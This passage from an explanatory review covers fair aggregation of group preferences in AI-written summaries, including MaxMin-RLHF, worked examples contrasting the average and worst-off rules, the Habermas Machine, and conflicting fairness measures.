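Chakraborty and colleagues generalize this. Let *η* be a group's share of the population and let *ε* measure how much more distinctive its preferences are than other groups'. The distance between the shared reward model and the one that would suit the group is at least *ε*(1 − *η*)/4*D*, where *D* is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer. They then show that this mismatch reduces the group's reward after training. The minimum loss is larger when the group is smaller or more distinctive, and when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weaker.

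They call this an impossibility result, which is true in a limited sense. A model trained on one shared reward can't serve a distinctive group as well as a model trained for that group alone. But if groups want incompatible summaries, no single model can be best for all of them, including the one the proposed method trains. The theorem is a good reason to record groups' preferences separately, but it doesn't show how to combine them.

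### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty and colleagues adopt an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their method doesn't need labels such as party or gender, but it needs several choices from each person, and someone must decide in advance how many groups to look for.

To find the groups, the program starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that average, so the group being helped can change from one round to the next.

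In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The model wrote positive but long reviews with a single reward, and positive, short ones with the worst-off rule. This was an easy case, because a review can be both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu 2 7B and had GPT-4 play users with different tastes. As the ratio between two groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, the single reward model's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. Its accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%.

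The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare the trained language models with the original. Averaged over three pairs of groups, a model trained on a single reward from a 10:1 mix won 45% of comparisons on the smaller group's preferences and 55% on the larger group's. The model trained with the worst-off rule won 57% on both. The groups used to train that model apparently came from an even mix of users, so a fairer comparison is a single reward trained on an even mix, which won about 53% on the preferences of the group that was the minority in the other mixes. Each model answered only 50 prompts, and no real users took part.

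### When two people decide for a hundred

Choosing between the average rule and the worst-off rule can be hard even when everyone's preferences are known. Suppose residents rate the council's two summaries from 0 to 10 as follows.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of 70 supporters | 9 | 6 |
| Rating from each of 30 opponents | 3 | 7 |
| Average over all residents | 7.2 | 6.3 |
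| Rating from the worse-off group | 3 | 6 |

The average rule chooses A and the worst-off rule chooses B. B seems reasonable because the supporters lose three points each but still find it acceptable, while the opponents gain four. A model that writes many summaries could do slightly better under the worst-off rule by writing A one time in seven and B otherwise, which would give both groups an average of about 6.4.

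Suppose instead that the two ambulance residents are a separate group and rate B only 4, because they want more than one sentence. Supporters still rate it 6 and the other 28 opponents 7. Summary C gives half its space to ambulances, and everyone rates it 5. The worst-off rule selects C, because its lowest rating is 5 and B's is 4. Two people gain one point each, 70 people lose one and 28 lose two. The average falls from 6.2 to 5.0.

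The rule would make the same choice even if the two residents were outnumbered by a million others. It stops favouring them only when another group would fall below 4. A tiny group that is hard to please can therefore determine the summary, even if the result is bad for everyone else, as long as no other group ends up worse off than the tiny group is now. If the council had told the program to look for only two groups, it would probably have put the ambulance residents with the other opponents and not identified them as the worst off.

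Finding the worst-off group from people's choices is also difficult because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both of the opponents' scores in the table would therefore predict the same choices. The opponents would then have 8 for A and 12 for B, while the supporters would still have 9 and 6. The lowest score would be 8 for A and 6 for B, so the worst-off rule would switch to A, although nobody had changed their mind. Developers need to measure each group's gain from a common starting point, such as the original model's answers, and the choice of starting point affects who counts as worst off.

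### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that aims to produce a statement the members of a small group will endorse. It predicts approval for each person instead of each group.

Each group member first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. An election rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the drafting and ranking, taking their criticisms into account.

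More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Opinions within groups also tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues compared the meaning of the texts numerically and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

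The machine's election rule can't by itself protect dissenters, because it always elects a draft that more than half the members rank first. If 70 of the 100 residents rank Summary A first, it wins, however much the other 30 dislike it. Dissenting views can still survive if the model includes them in the drafts, if members ask for them in their criticisms, or if people in the majority like a statement that acknowledges the other side.

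Bakker and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier system from the same laboratory in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. When they secretly left some members' opinions out while generating a group's statement, those members were more likely to disagree with it.

A statement that a group endorses isn't necessarily a good summary of its opinions. Supporters and opponents of a street closure might all accept "The council should consider access carefully before it changes the street". A councillor who read only that sentence wouldn't learn that 70 residents wanted the closure, or that six had explained why they couldn't use another entrance.

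### Other measures and missing labels

A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another, even when both are meant to capture the same standard. *REFER* checked proportional shares in summaries of political tweets in two ways. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to count opinions and act as an unbiased person, the gap in word shares shrank slightly, from 8.71 to 8.63, but the gap measured by a classifier that judged each sentence grew from 34.3 to 38.3.

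Li and colleagues' two measures also conflicted. When they trained Gemma without altering the input, its Coverage Parity was better than with the full method (0.003 compared with 0.005), but its Equal Coverage was slightly worse. The conflict can be sharper between different standards, since Equal Coverage and proportional shares rank Summaries A and B in opposite orders.

Later changes to a model can also affect its fairness. In *Less Is More?*, Huang and colleagues found that removing parameters to shrink models tended to make their opinion summaries less fair, even where general quality held up. They didn't test models already trained for fairness, so the results don't show how well the effect of that training lasts after a model is compressed.

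Another common difficulty is that methods need information about groups or people that a council may not have. The table shows what information each method needs and when.

| Method | Needed in training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| REFER | Nothing | Names for the sides |
| Belief-level aggregation | Nothing | A list of aspects |
| FairExtract and FairGPT | Nothing | A group label for every comment |
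| FairPO | A group label for every document | Nothing |
| Overton-pluralistic training | Lists of reference perspectives | Nothing |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several choices from each person | Nothing |
| Habermas Machine | People's opinions and their ratings of statements | Each member's opinion and criticisms |

A language model can guess missing labels, but its mistakes would affect the quotas, as wrong gender labels did for Dash and colleagues' program. Methods that need labels only in training would spare the council this problem, but Li and colleagues trained and tested their models on one kind of text at a time, and leave training on several kinds at once to future work. A model that has learned to balance positive and negative product reviews may not balance residents for and against a street closure, and it has not been trained to distinguish the wheelchair user's objection from the shopkeeper's.
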